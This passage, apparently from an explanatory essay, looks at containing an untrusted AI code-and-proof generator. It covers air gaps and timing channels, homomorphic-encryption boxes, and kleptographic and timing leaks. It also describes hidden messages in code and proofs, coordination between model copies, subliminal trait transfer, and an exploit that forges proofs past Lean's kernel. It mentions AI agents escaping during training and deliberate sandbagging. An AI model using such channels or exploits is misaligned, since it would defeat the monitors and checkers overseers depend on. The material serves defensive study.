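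An air gap still lets through physical effects such as heat, radio waves and changes in power use. Bob raised this objection to Alice's chamber on the Moon. The generator can exploit these side channels only if something receives the signal, such as another AI system with a sensor or a person who studies the measurements. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping other computers away and recording as little as possible.

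The timing of an answer is easier to control. If the generator can answer at any second within ten minutes, it can use its choice among 600 moments to send log₂ 600, or about 9.2, extra bits per answer, whatever the answer is. If the filter always releases the result at the end of the ten minutes, as in Christiano's scheme, the timing carries no information.

### Running the generator under encryption

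Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* relied on a box he had described shortly before, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). The box uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without being able to read it.

In a toy version, the secret key is an odd number, such as 101. Encryption adds the bit to a small even number and a multiple of 101, so a 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and a 0 might become 0 + 8 + 606 = 614. Decryption divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. For 714 the remainder is 7, which is odd, so the bit is 1. For 614 it is 8, which is even, so the bit is 0.

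A computer without the key can still calculate with these numbers. Their sum, 1,328, leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by the key, which is odd because exactly one of the two bits is 1. Their product, 438,396, leaves 56, which is even because the bits are not both 1. These two operations and the constant 1 are enough to build any computation, so the computer can run any program, including an AI, while handling only large numbers that look random.

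The difficulty is that the remainders grow. If the computer multiplies the product by 714 again, the remainder should be 56 × 7 = 392. That is more than 101, so the division leaves 89 instead, which is odd, and the result decrypts to 1 when the right answer is 0. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to refresh encrypted data before this happens, so that a computation can continue indefinitely. (Real schemes use far larger numbers, since anyone could guess a key of 101, and a public key that lets people encrypt without being able to decrypt.)

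To use the box for verified software, the operators would encrypt the generator and the specification and run the generator for a fixed number of steps. They would then delete the generator, run the proof checker on its encrypted answer, and decrypt a single bit that shows whether the proof passed. They would decrypt the program only if it did.

Christiano argues that the encrypted AI cannot affect anything outside. If it could cause a detectable effect, such as a distinctive pattern of radio noise, an observer could distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program by listening for that pattern. But the encryption makes it infeasible to tell two encrypted programs apart without the key. Unlike any sandbox or air gap, the encryption therefore also covers side channels that nobody has thought of yet.

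The encryption's security depends on two conditions. The first is that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, and AI has recently solved many problems that mathematicians could not. The second is that the decryption key stays secret. The operators need it to read the result, and computers that use a key tend to leak traces of it as radiation. Christiano thought that a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key from these traces, and suggested using a quantum computer for the steps that involve the key.

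The computing resources required are a more immediate obstacle. Each encrypted bit takes up far more space than a plain one, and the refreshing adds a great deal of computation. Christiano called the schemes of 2010 very inefficient. They have improved a lot since then, but encrypted computation is still much slower than ordinary computation. If it were a thousand times slower, a six-week search would take about 115 years, or would need a thousand times as much hardware to finish in six weeks.

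Encryption would also stop operators from monitoring the reasoning that the generator writes while it works, which is one of the safeguards OpenAI uses with its models. Operators would be giving up a safeguard that often works for one that works completely or not at all. The box would also protect only the search, and OpenAI's agents first got out during training, so the developer would have to pay to train the generator under encryption as well.

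In a comment on Christiano's proposal, Yudkowsky doubted that people could ever verify that an AI built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the proposal's weak point. For verified software, a proof checker replaces that test, so the question becomes whether people can write the right specification.

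Another commenter argued that a sealed AI could still influence people through their moral concerns. For example, it might create extraordinary people in its mind, and its operators might then hesitate to delete it. Christiano replied that if an AI could sway people without communicating with them, the danger would exist before anyone put the AI in a box, and even before anyone could design it, so the box would not add to the danger.

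### Theft and misuse

Even a perfectly contained generator would do what its operators asked. The proof checker tests only whether a program meets its specification, so a criminal could specify a program that disables a hospital's computers. With the proof, the criminal would know that the attack works, at least against the version of the hospital's system that the specification describes. Omohundro's gatekeepers could block some uses of such a program, but only on machines that have them.

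Outsiders might also steal the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run their own copy. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that had led the attack and tightened access to its other models. It also warned that many outside models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon have comparable abilities and that people might use them for deliberate attacks. Guarding one generator therefore helps only for a limited time.

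Encrypted weights would be useless to a thief without the key. But if the developer trained the generator in the ordinary way, an unencrypted copy existed first, and someone could steal that. Christiano agreed that merely keeping the code of such a system was probably dangerous.

The generator could also try to copy itself out, but it would need a fast connection. At 1,000 bits per second, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. A slow side channel could carry a password or instructions to an accomplice, but not the generator itself.

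## What harm a program can do within its specification

Even if the generator is perfectly contained, people will run the program it produces on real data with real access. A hostile generator could use the choices the specification leaves open to make that program do harm.

### What the sorting routine may still do

The specification determines which list the sorting routine returns, but not how fast the routine runs, how much memory it uses or what it does to files and the network.

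A fast method needs about 20 million comparisons to sort a million numbers, and a slow one needs about 500 billion. At a billion comparisons per second, the first takes a fiftieth of a second and the second more than eight minutes. A malicious sorting routine could use the fast method unless the first few numbers matched a secret pattern, and then switch to the slow one. Testers would almost never find the pattern, and the proof of correctness would still hold because both methods sort correctly. Anyone who knew the pattern could then tie up a server by sending it a few lists that match.

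Even without malice, programs verified against the same specification can differ greatly in how well they run. Henniger and colleagues timed programs that two models had written from the same Djinnlang specifications. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude Fable 5.1's solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds, even after each model had a round to optimise its code. GPT-6 Astra's first data compressor crashed on all three large test files because it ran out of stack memory, which its correctness proof didn't cover.

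Running time can also reveal data. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys by measuring how long encryption software took (*DALC-CT*, 2026). *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two routines that compare a submitted string with a secret key, byte by byte. One stops at the first mismatch, while the other always goes through the whole key. They return the same answers, so both meet any specification that covers only the answers.

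If a routine that checks a key runs slightly longer for each correct byte, an attacker can find the key one byte at a time. A 16-byte key then takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 256¹⁶, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, without the timing information.

### Encryption that works and still gives away the key

Cryptographers have the clearest theory of programs that do their job correctly but harm their users. In the 1990s Adam Young and Moti Yung began to study what they called kleptography, in which the maker of an encryption product builds in a secret way to extract users' keys from its normal-looking output. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014) analysed a version they called an algorithm-substitution attack, in which a saboteur replaces an encryption program with a sabotaged one. The sabotaged program's output must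 still decrypt normally, or users would notice.

The attack works because most encryption is randomised. The program picks a random number each time it encrypts, so many different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message. Suppose that the user's key is 1011, and that the saboteur has built into the program a secret rule that labels every possible ciphertext 0 or 1. For the first message, the program picks at random among the valid ciphertexts labelled 1, for the second among those labelled 0, and for the third and fourth among those labelled 1. The saboteur intercepts the four ciphertexts and applies the rule to each to recover the key.

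The program fails to send a bit only if all eight ciphertexts have the wrong label, which happens about 1 time in 256. With 128 valid ciphertexts per message, the chance of failure is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Leaking a real 128-bit key takes 128 messages. Bellare and colleagues proved that users cannot detect the attack from the ciphertexts, even if they know their own keys, as long as the labels look random to anyone without the saboteur's secret. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) extends the attack from leaking keys to leaking any message the saboteur chooses.

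A natural specification for an encryption program is that decrypting its output with the right key returns the original message. The dishonest program meets this specification, so a generator could supply the program along with a valid proof.

Bellare and colleagues also proved when such an attack is impossible. A scheme has unique ciphertexts if, for a given key, message and state of the decryption program, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. The state can be a count of the messages so far, which makes the ciphertext differ when a user sends the same message twice. Let the saboteur's advantage be

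2 × (probability of correctly telling the dishonest program from the honest one) − 1

For a scheme with unique ciphertexts, any dishonest program whose output always decrypts correctly provably gives the saboteur an advantage of exactly 0. Only the honest program's ciphertext decrypts correctly, so the dishonest program has to output the same one. A deterministic honest program isn't enough, because the decryption program might also accept ciphertexts that the honest program never produces.

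Testing cannot easily establish the theorem's assumption that every ciphertext decrypts correctly. A program could encrypt every message correctly except one secret trigger, for which it outputs the key. With 2¹²⁸ possible triggers, no test would find it. A formal proof covers every message, including the trigger, so the theorem suits verified programs better than the closed-source software that Bellare and colleagues considered.

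Users who want randomised encryption can get similar protection by supplying the random number themselves and specifying which ciphertext the program must produce from it. They then need a trustworthy source of random numbers. *Cliptography* presents a random-number generator and a signature scheme designed to stay secure even if a saboteur has tampered with all their algorithms.

The theorem covers only the ciphertext. Bellare and colleagues point out that a dishonest program could convey the key by varying when it sends its ciphertexts. The protocol around the encryption may also need random numbers, for instance when two computers first agree on a key, and a dishonest program could hide the key in those numbers.

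### Why secrecy involves more than one run

A more ambitious specification would rule out every leak by requiring that the program reveal nothing about the key. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why an ordinary specification cannot express this requirement. An inspector can check the rule "never write to the network after reading a file" by looking at the record of each run separately. But if a program prints 1, the record of that run doesn't show whether it leaked anything, because that depends on what the program would have printed if the key had been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a program's possible runs a hyperproperty.

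In one example, a system may print 0, 1 or a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 cannot infer the secret, because the system could have printed 1 either way. Suppose a programmer delivers a version that always prints the secret bit. This version reveals the secret, even though the original system allowed every one of its runs.

Programmers normally rely on refinement, which means starting with a specification that allows many behaviours and narrowing it down. Ordinary properties that hold for all the allowed behaviours also hold for those that remain, but secrecy may be lost. A generator also refines a specification when it turns it into a program, and its choices can create a leak that the specification seemed to exclude.

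A stricter rule survives refinement. Observational determinism requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to an observer. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

π and π′ are any two runs, l is the public input, o is what the observer sees, and G means "at every moment". The system that may print 0, 1 or the secret already breaks this rule, because two of its runs can start alike and print different values. If a system obeys the rule, it will still obey it after some of its runs are removed, because every remaining pair still satisfies the rule.

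The two-run rule covers only what the specification's writers include in o, so if they leave out running time, the rule doesn't restrict it. The rule is also too strict for ciphertexts, which have to depend on the key and the message. An encryption program therefore needs a requirement like unique ciphertexts for its output and the two-run rule for its running time.

Ordinary proof tools can check the rule using self-composition. The prover joins the program to a second copy of itself with renamed variables, and shows that if the two copies start with equal public variables, they end with equal public variables, whatever the secrets are. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works for any safety requirement whose violation a fixed number of runs can expose, using that many copies of the program. Some forms of secrecy require that for every run there exists another with certain properties.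 Finkbeiner notes that these are harder to check automatically, and that each further switch between "for every" and "there exists" exponentially increases the computation needed.

### What current proofs cover

Amazon's s2n-bignum is a library of 615 cryptographic arithmetic routines written in assembly language. Earlier proofs had established that the routines compute the right results. Mazzucato and colleagues proved that several of them, including one for modular inversion, are also constant-time, meaning that their running time doesn't depend on secret data. These proofs cover the machine code itself, which matters because a compiler can reintroduce timing differences into carefully written code, as *DALC-CT* warns.

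The largest projects with AI-written proofs have tried to prove less about leaks. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI agents to verify 16,700 lines of Rust, partly from SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. The 237,000 lines of Lean show that the code follows the published standards and never stops with an error. Formalising, implementing and verifying another algorithm now takes an agent about a week, plus a few days of human review.

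Programmers wrote the code in a constant-time style, but Ho and colleagues did not prove that it leaks no secrets. SymCrypt's developers instead look for leaks in the compiled code with automated tests and symbolic execution, which explores many paths through a program at once. These checks give reasonable protection against known kinds of leak in code written by honest programmers. An adversary who knew the checks could design a leak that evades them, and an agent that writes both the code and the proof would be in a good position to do this.

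### Removing the freedom to be slow or to act

Djinnlang's rule that each input has only one correct output would stop the ciphertext attack, but it doesn't constrain running time. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could deliberately write code that runs slowly on some inputs, and they want future versions to let programmers specify bounds on running time. They don't expect this to be enough for the most timing-sensitive cryptography.

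A specification that allowed at most 30 million steps to sort a million numbers would rule out the naive method, which takes eight minutes. The routine could still leak data by varying the number of steps it takes. An observer who could count the steps would learn up to log₂ 30,000,000, or about 25 bits, from each run. To close this channel, the specification would have to require that the number of steps depend only on the length of the list. Easy lists would then take as long as hard ones. Even then, the hardware could make identical steps take different amounts of time.

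Only a limit on each request, rather than on the average response time, protects a user whom the generator has singled out. A service could average one second while making one user in a thousand wait ten minutes, if it answered the others quickly enough. An inspector can also check a limit of one second per request by examining each run separately, but not an average over all runs, which Clarkson and Schneider classify as a hyperproperty.

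The simplest way to prevent outside effects is to use a language in which programs cannot cause any. Djinnlang's functions can only compute a result from their inputs, so a sorting function cannot send its list to a third party. The checking tool also rejects commands that import outside code, since that code could give the program access to files and networks.

Most useful software has to perform actions, which Djinnlang handles with procedures. The programmer specifies which actions occur and in what order, and the model writes only a function that computes the next step. The translator mechanically generates the code that performs that step, and the model never touches this code. The model therefore cannot add actions, but it can still affect how long each step takes to compute.

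### Checking each effect before it happens

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, assume that an adversary wrote the code. They argue that a proof is not enough for programs whose effects nobody can undo, because it describes a model of the hardware. If the model is wrong, the proof fails with no warning before the damage is done. They would let the program propose actions but let only a small handwritten component, the mediator, carry them out.

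One example is a disk driver, which turns the operating system's requests into commands for a disk. Suppose the operating system asks the driver to write data at block 100.

1. The mediator passes the request to the driver and keeps its own copy.
2. The driver asks which positions in the disk's command queue are free.
3. The driver proposes a command, including a queue position.
4. The mediator compares the command with its copy of the request and checks that the position is free.
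5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the result that the disk reports.

When a request is to write data at block 100, a hostile driver might propose writing it at block 200, which would overwrite something else. Block 200 is a legal address and the driver has permission to read the data, so a check that looked only at permissions would allow the command. The mediator refuses it because the block doesn't match the request. This protection doesn't depend on how the driver works, so users can replace the driver with a newly generated one without redoing any proofs.

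This works only if the mediator can tell what each action means. It can identify the operation from a disk command, but not from a file system's writes to individual blocks. The same write could create a folder, delete one or corrupt the disk, and the mediator would have to reconstruct much of the file system to tell which.

Hu and colleagues have not built the system, so nobody knows how much it would slow a real driver. Their guarantee does not cover timing, faults in the specification, or a driver that does nothing or always picks the worst action allowed. A driver can also leak information through its choice of queue position. With 32 free positions, each command could send five bits to anyone who can watch the queue, such as a dishonest disk manufacturer.

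Their criticism of proofs applies less to software whose proofs extend down to a trusted model of the machine, and they accept that such software needs no mediator. The two methods also work well together, because a proof makes the driver's proposals likely to pass, and the mediator stops the harmful ones if the proof rested on a false assumption.

### Correct programs that do harm together

Users rarely run one program alone, and programs that are each harmless can be harmful in combination. For example, one program might save space by deleting files from a laptop once they are backed up. Another program's specification might allow, but not require, it to delete backups of files that are no longer on the laptop. Each program can meet its own specification, but together they can destroy every file. A hostile generator that wrote both programs could choose to make the second one delete the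 backups.

Two programs can together leak a secret that neither reveals alone. Suppose the secret is 1011. One program publishes a random string, 0110. The other publishes 1101, which has a 1 wherever the secret and the random string differ. Each published string looks random on its own, but anyone who has both can compare them and recover the secret. A check that examines each program's output separately would pass both programs.

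Clarkson and Schneider discuss a general form of this problem, in which a system splits a secret into several pieces and must never release all of them. A prover can check this rule for a known number of pieces by joining that many copies of the system, but no fixed number of copies is enough if the rule has to hold for any number of pieces.

Proving that verified parts work together as intended is easier than proving that the combination is secure. In the SymCrypt project, the specification of one encryption algorithm refers to the specification of a hash function it uses, so the proof of the algorithm also covers how it calls the hash function. But this shows only that the combination computes the right result. CPS-VO's *Verification of Hyperproperties*, a project page from 2014, described building secure systems from components with known security properties as an important and unsolved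 problem.

Ruling out joint harm requires a specification for the whole system, including programs that other people wrote and may later change. Where that isn't feasible, users can limit the danger by restricting which programs share data or act on the same files. In the backup example, a rule that no automatic program may delete the last copy of a file would be enough, but somebody would have to think of it in advance.

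## Whether verified code and proofs can carry hidden messages

The text of a program or its proof can carry information even if nobody runs the program. A generator that can write the same line in two ways can send one bit to whoever reads the line by choosing between them.

### How much a valid text can carry

The capacity of an output, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs that the users would have accepted. Suppose a checker would accept eight texts. The generator and its reader can number these from 0 to 7, and the generator can send log₂ 8 = 3 bits by delivering the text whose number is the message. If the checker would accept only one text, the capacity is log₂ 1 = 0.

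If a program has 1,000 places where either of two equivalent expressions could be used, such as a + b or b + a for whole numbers, it can be written in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Its text can therefore carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a long sentence or seven 128-bit encryption keys.

Proofs can hide more data than code because they are longer. With one free bit per line, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could carry about 2.1 megabytes, as much text as several novels. Storing a one-terabyte generator would still take about 470,000 such proofs. Nobody has measured how many free bits the proof has, but one per line is a reasonable guess. For example, a hundred lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in any order, and the choice of order can encode log₂(100!), or about 525 bits.

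### Hiding a message where nobody will notice it

Steganography means hiding the existence of a message. In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated it with two prisoners who plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they send. Encrypted letters would make the warden suspicious, so the prisoners must hide their plans in letters that look ordinary. By the classical standard, they succeed if letters with a hidden message are statistically indistinguishable from letters without one (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*). A proof checker is poor at detecting hidden messages because it rejects invalid steps but accepts odd wording, which could carry a message.

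In *Hydan*, El-Khalil and Keromytis (2004) hid data in executable programs. Processors often have several instructions with the same effect. For example, adding 50 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −50, so an addition can stand for 0 and a subtraction for 1. Their tool encrypts a message, then encodes it by swapping equivalent instructions throughout the program, without changing the program's size or behavior. On average it could hide one bit in every 110 bits of code, and a 210-kilobyte program could hold 1.44 kilobytes.

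Anyone who counted the instructions could easily detect this, because compilers strongly prefer one instruction from each set. Keeping to the usual proportions reduced the rate of hidden data on the operating system OpenBSD from 1 bit in 106 to 1 in 5,099. El-Khalil and Keromytis thought that short messages such as keys would still fit in many programs.

Users of verified software would normally compile it themselves, so the generator would have to hide its message in the source code. Developers already hide identifying marks in their source code to trace copies. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes a tool that changes the style of variable names, for instance from num_val to NumVal, and swaps the two sides of some operations. It stores a 24-bit identifier and recovers it every time if nobody has altered the code. *CLASP* (2025) uses a language model to make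 such changes and stores up to 32 bits in a program, whereas three rival methods did little better than guessing when the message was longer than 8 bits.

These amounts are small partly because the first tool stores its bits redundantly, as a watermark should survive editing. A generator whose text reaches the reader unchanged can instead use each free choice for a new bit.

Ordinary prose has far more room for hidden messages than code or proofs do. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model's ranking of possible next words. It records the rank of each word in the secret text, then writes a text on another subject using words with the same ranks. Anyone with the same model and starting instructions can reverse the process. Most word choices made this way would break a proof, but they would work in the comments around it.

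### Who could read it

The AI could write a message to people in comments or variable names, or hide it in any published program for an accomplice who knows the encoding. Another copy of the AI is a more likely reader, because developers will often ask an AI system to extend or repair code that an earlier copy wrote. The two copies might not need to agree on an encoding in advance, since each could work out what the other would do.

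*For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested this with a game. One copy of a model saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A second copy, with no memory of the first, read the descriptions and had to name the target. The researchers ran each of 300 word pairs twice, switching the target the second time, and counted a success only if the second copy was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

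Five of the seven models succeeded on more than 90% of pairs when they could signal openly, often by writing "this is the target". Shirnin and Kudelya then told the first copy to conceal its signal, and counted a pair as a failure if an inspecting model noticed a signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 91.7% of pairs, but the next best model succeeded on 64.0% and the worst on 4.7%. Different models could also signal to each other, though less reliably. Mixed teams succeeded 40% to 83% of the time on 30 pairs that three of the models had each solved with their own copies.

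Each success conveyed only a choice between two words, and both copies knew they were playing. Shirnin and Kudelya warn against concluding that models would behave this way when they write code without such a goal.

Models can also hide short phrases if they have an encoding rule. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller models to hide phrases in 7,200 answers to ordinary requests, using six rules, and then to read the phrases back. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 89% of its own messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 59% and GPT-5.4-mini 53%. Some of these recoveries were probably guesses, because when the researchers changed one letter of a hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases.

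The models sometimes chose patterns that were not in the rules. Asked to encode a phrase in binary, Gemini often used words with an even number of letters for 0 and an odd number for 1. Words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters then give 01110011, the ASCII code for "s". The researchers' original search overlooked this. After they extended it to six such patterns, it found messages in 706 texts, but 946 of the successful recoveries remained unexplained. An inspector who finds no known pattern therefore has little reason to conclude that a text contains no hidden message.

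A monitor from another model family may miss the message too. When three models were given the same 158 texts with messages hidden in their word lengths, Gemini decoded 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini decoded 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded one.

Training can make models better at hiding messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes TrojanStego, an experiment that trained models to leak 32-bit secrets in normal-looking answers. A receiver recovered the secrets with 87% accuracy, and with more than 97% by taking a majority vote over three answers. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that AI agents can improvise hidden channels without a prearranged code or any negotiation.

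### What a later model could absorb

Code with a checked proof is attractive training data, so developers may well train new models on the generator's output. A new model could pick up traits of the generator from this text without decoding any message. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model, for example, that it loved cats, and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model, the "student", on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that traits also passed through code, even after rigorous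 filtering.

Nobody fully understands how this works, but later research cited by Nief and colleagues traced the signal to places where the teacher and student would have chosen different numbers. When the researchers excluded those places from training, the effect disappeared. So the trait travels through free choices, as a hidden message would, even if the teacher doesn't intend to send one.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and 10,000 number sequences per student. In one series, a wolf-loving teacher raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the share was only 13% to 20% when the student's general instructions differed from those in training. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that reduces computation by training a small addition to a model's weights and leaving the originals unchanged. The effect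 vanished when all the weights were retrained, and preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred. Nief and colleagues consider the channel unstable. They could not examine the strongest original results, which used OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works.

The original effect appeared between models with a common origin, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. Nature Asia notes that a favourite animal is a very simple trait. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports some transfer of traits between model families through normal-looking prose, including a liking for Catholicism or Stalin. None of the experiments shows that a complex goal can spread this way. If one could, a proof checker would not stop it, because all the choices that carry it are valid.

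### Whether anyone has found a hidden message

There is no known case of a model hiding a message in verified code or a formal proof. The experiments show that models can hide messages when people ask or train them to, or give them a task that requires it. This is weak evidence that a model would do so unprompted.

The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because the usual checks don't test for hidden messages. ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) lists the four criteria that the Lean community applied to the Riemann proof: the statement had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that statement, and the proof had to be valid. A proof could meet all four criteria and still contain two megabytes of hidden text.

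To find a message by statistics, an inspector needs samples of clean text for comparison, and nobody knows which of a powerful generator's outputs are clean. Anwar and colleagues therefore propose studying what readers can do with a text. They compare a suspected receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and define

steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the text − trusted model's gain from the text

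Suppose a copy of the generator solves 40% of a set of tasks, and 70% after reading a verified library, while the trusted model improves only from 40% to 45%. The copy gains 25 percentage points more than the trusted model, which suggests that the library contains something only the copy can use. In principle, this comparison can expose even a message that leaves no statistical trace in the text. But the testers have to choose tasks for which the message is useful, and a copy that suspects a test could do badly on purpose.

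### Reducing what the text can carry

Users can remove much of the capacity for hidden messages without having to find one. The easiest step is to discard the proof once the checker has accepted it. Only one bit then gets out, namely whether the proof passed, as with Christiano's filter. These bits can add up, since a generator that receives 1,000 specifications can send up to 1,000 bits by choosing which to leave unproved. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests that users commit in advance to a rule that sets each question based on the earlier responses. A refusal can then change the next question only in ways the users have already planned. The program keeps its full capacity, because users need it and so can't discard it.

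If developers discard the proof, nobody can recheck it when someone finds a soundness bug in the checker, and the generator has to start afresh when the program changes. Mathematicians would lose more by discarding proofs. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof themselves, according to ITHome, and the Lean community hopes that others will explain the proof's new ideas. For software, a reasonable compromise is to store the proof where only proof checkers can read it.

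For the program's text, a simple tool can delete comments, number the variables and put interchangeable parts in alphabetical order. If it fixes 900 of the 1,000 two-way choices in the earlier example, 100 bits remain for a hidden message. This takes little computing power, but it removes names and comments that help people read the code. The proof must also be adapted to the rewritten program and checked again, unless users are willing to add the tool to the trusted base.

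No tool can always rewrite equivalent programs into the same form. Such a tool could decide whether any two programs were equivalent by comparing their forms, and *ChopChop* (2025) points out that this problem is undecidable in general. Practical standard forms leave some choices open. For example, the one in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) preserves the order in which a program declares its variables. Ten variables can be declared in 3,628,800 different orders, so the choice of order can encode about 22 bits of a hidden message.

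A tool that rewrites each file separately would also miss data hidden in the arrangement of the files. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) describes a way to hide data in the choice of folder for each source file. Nine real software projects each had room for 249 to 2,166 bits. In 216 trials, changes inside the files, including renaming all local variables, destroyed no bits.

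A more thorough measure is to have a weaker but trusted AI system write the final program and proof, perhaps from a short outline by the generator. If the outline consists of 50 multiple-choice answers with four options each, at most 100 bits can pass from the generator into the final text, however long that text is. The trusted system must be able to fill in everything else, so this works worst on the hard problems that people want a powerful generator to solve.

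Letting the trusted system read the generator's full solution would make the trusted system's job easier, but could let more of a hidden message through. Anwar and colleagues note that some hidden messages survive paraphrasing. For instance, a message encoded in the order of a proof's main steps would survive if the trusted system rewrote each step but kept the order.

Requiring the shortest solution, with ties broken alphabetically, would reduce the capacity for hidden messages to zero. Without the tie-break, a generator choosing among 16 equally short solutions could send four bits. But users would find it hard to confirm that no shorter solution exists. Checking this with the questions in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* depends on the generator's motives, and checking it with an interactive proof may take too much computation. If users trust the generator's claim without checking,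 it can choose any solution short enough for them to believe it is the shortest.

A limit on length is much easier to enforce. At one bit per line, the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof could carry about 9.5 kilobytes instead of 2.1 megabytes. A length limit suits proofs better than programs, because the shortest program is often slow.

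## Whether the generator can deceive the proof checker

All the precautions that limit what a program may do or reveal depend on the checker rejecting invalid proofs. If a generator could get an invalid proof accepted, it wouldn't need to look for gaps in the specification. In Lean's logic, every statement follows from False, the standard name for a statement that can never be true. A generator that got the checker to accept a proof of False could therefore extend it to a "proof" that any program meets any specification.

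### From source text to proof term

Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type of whole numbers. To prove that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true, an author can tell Lean to run a standard search procedure. A stage called elaboration runs the procedure and produces a proof term, which here is a function that takes a proof of "p and q", splits it into its two halves and pairs them in the opposite order. The kernel works out from the term alone what it proves and checks that this matches the statement. If the procedure had failed to swap the halves, the term would prove "p and q" instead of "q and p", and the kernel would reject it.

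Honest mistakes in the search procedure therefore do no harm. But a proof's author can also add notation and procedures, and elaboration runs the code for them, which can read and write files. A hostile author could change what the word "theorem" does, so that Lean proves something other than what the reader sees. The code could also replace the Lean program on the user's disk. Importing a file can be enough to run such code.

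The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. For a colleague's proof, the double check marks in Lean's editor are enough. More cautious users list the axioms the proof uses, or run a tool called lean4checker, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again. Even when the kernel is correct, users who rely on the rest of Lean to tell them what it checked can be misled. Discussing the bug that DeepSeek's prover exploited, Rute (2025) pointed out that if Lean drops a theorem entirely, the kernel finds no errors because it has nothing to check.

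*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) gives a few lines of code that make Lean accept a forged proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. During elaboration, the code builds a malformed number in memory, in effect a negative whole number where Lean allows only zero and above. The kernel's fast arithmetic then finds that this number is neither greater than nor less than or equal to a constant of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. Fermat's theorem follows from this contradiction, and the proof's list of axioms contains nothing unusual.

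Both lean4checker and SafeVerify, another checking tool, accepted the forged proof because they load Lean's compiled files directly into memory, including the malformed number. Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for hostile proofs, first writes the proof out as text. This turns the malformed number into an ordinary 4,294,967,296, so the proof fails. SafeVerify's maintainer released a fix within six hours. But Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, expected attackers to find many similar tricks, and said the only consistent defence was never to load a stranger's compiled files.

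### Checking against a trusted statement

Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes a procedure that keeps the hostile code away from the final check.

1. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem, with a gap where the proof should be.
2. Comparator builds the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports the result as text.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition that the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
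4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user permits.
5. The kernel checks the exported proof. The user can also have nanoda check it, which is a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust.

With nanoda switched on, one of the two kernels can be faulty as long as the other is correct. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its code could have altered the challenge file.

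Comparator gives weaker protection for new software than for a mathematical theorem. When the generator writes the program as well as the proof, the challenge has to leave the program's definition open, and Comparator's documentation warns that solutions can exploit such gaps. In its example, someone asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the solver fill in a blank with an equivalent statement. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but the solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Lean's developers say that a person or another program must always review such solutions.

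### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with the help of AI. The proof was false, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it.

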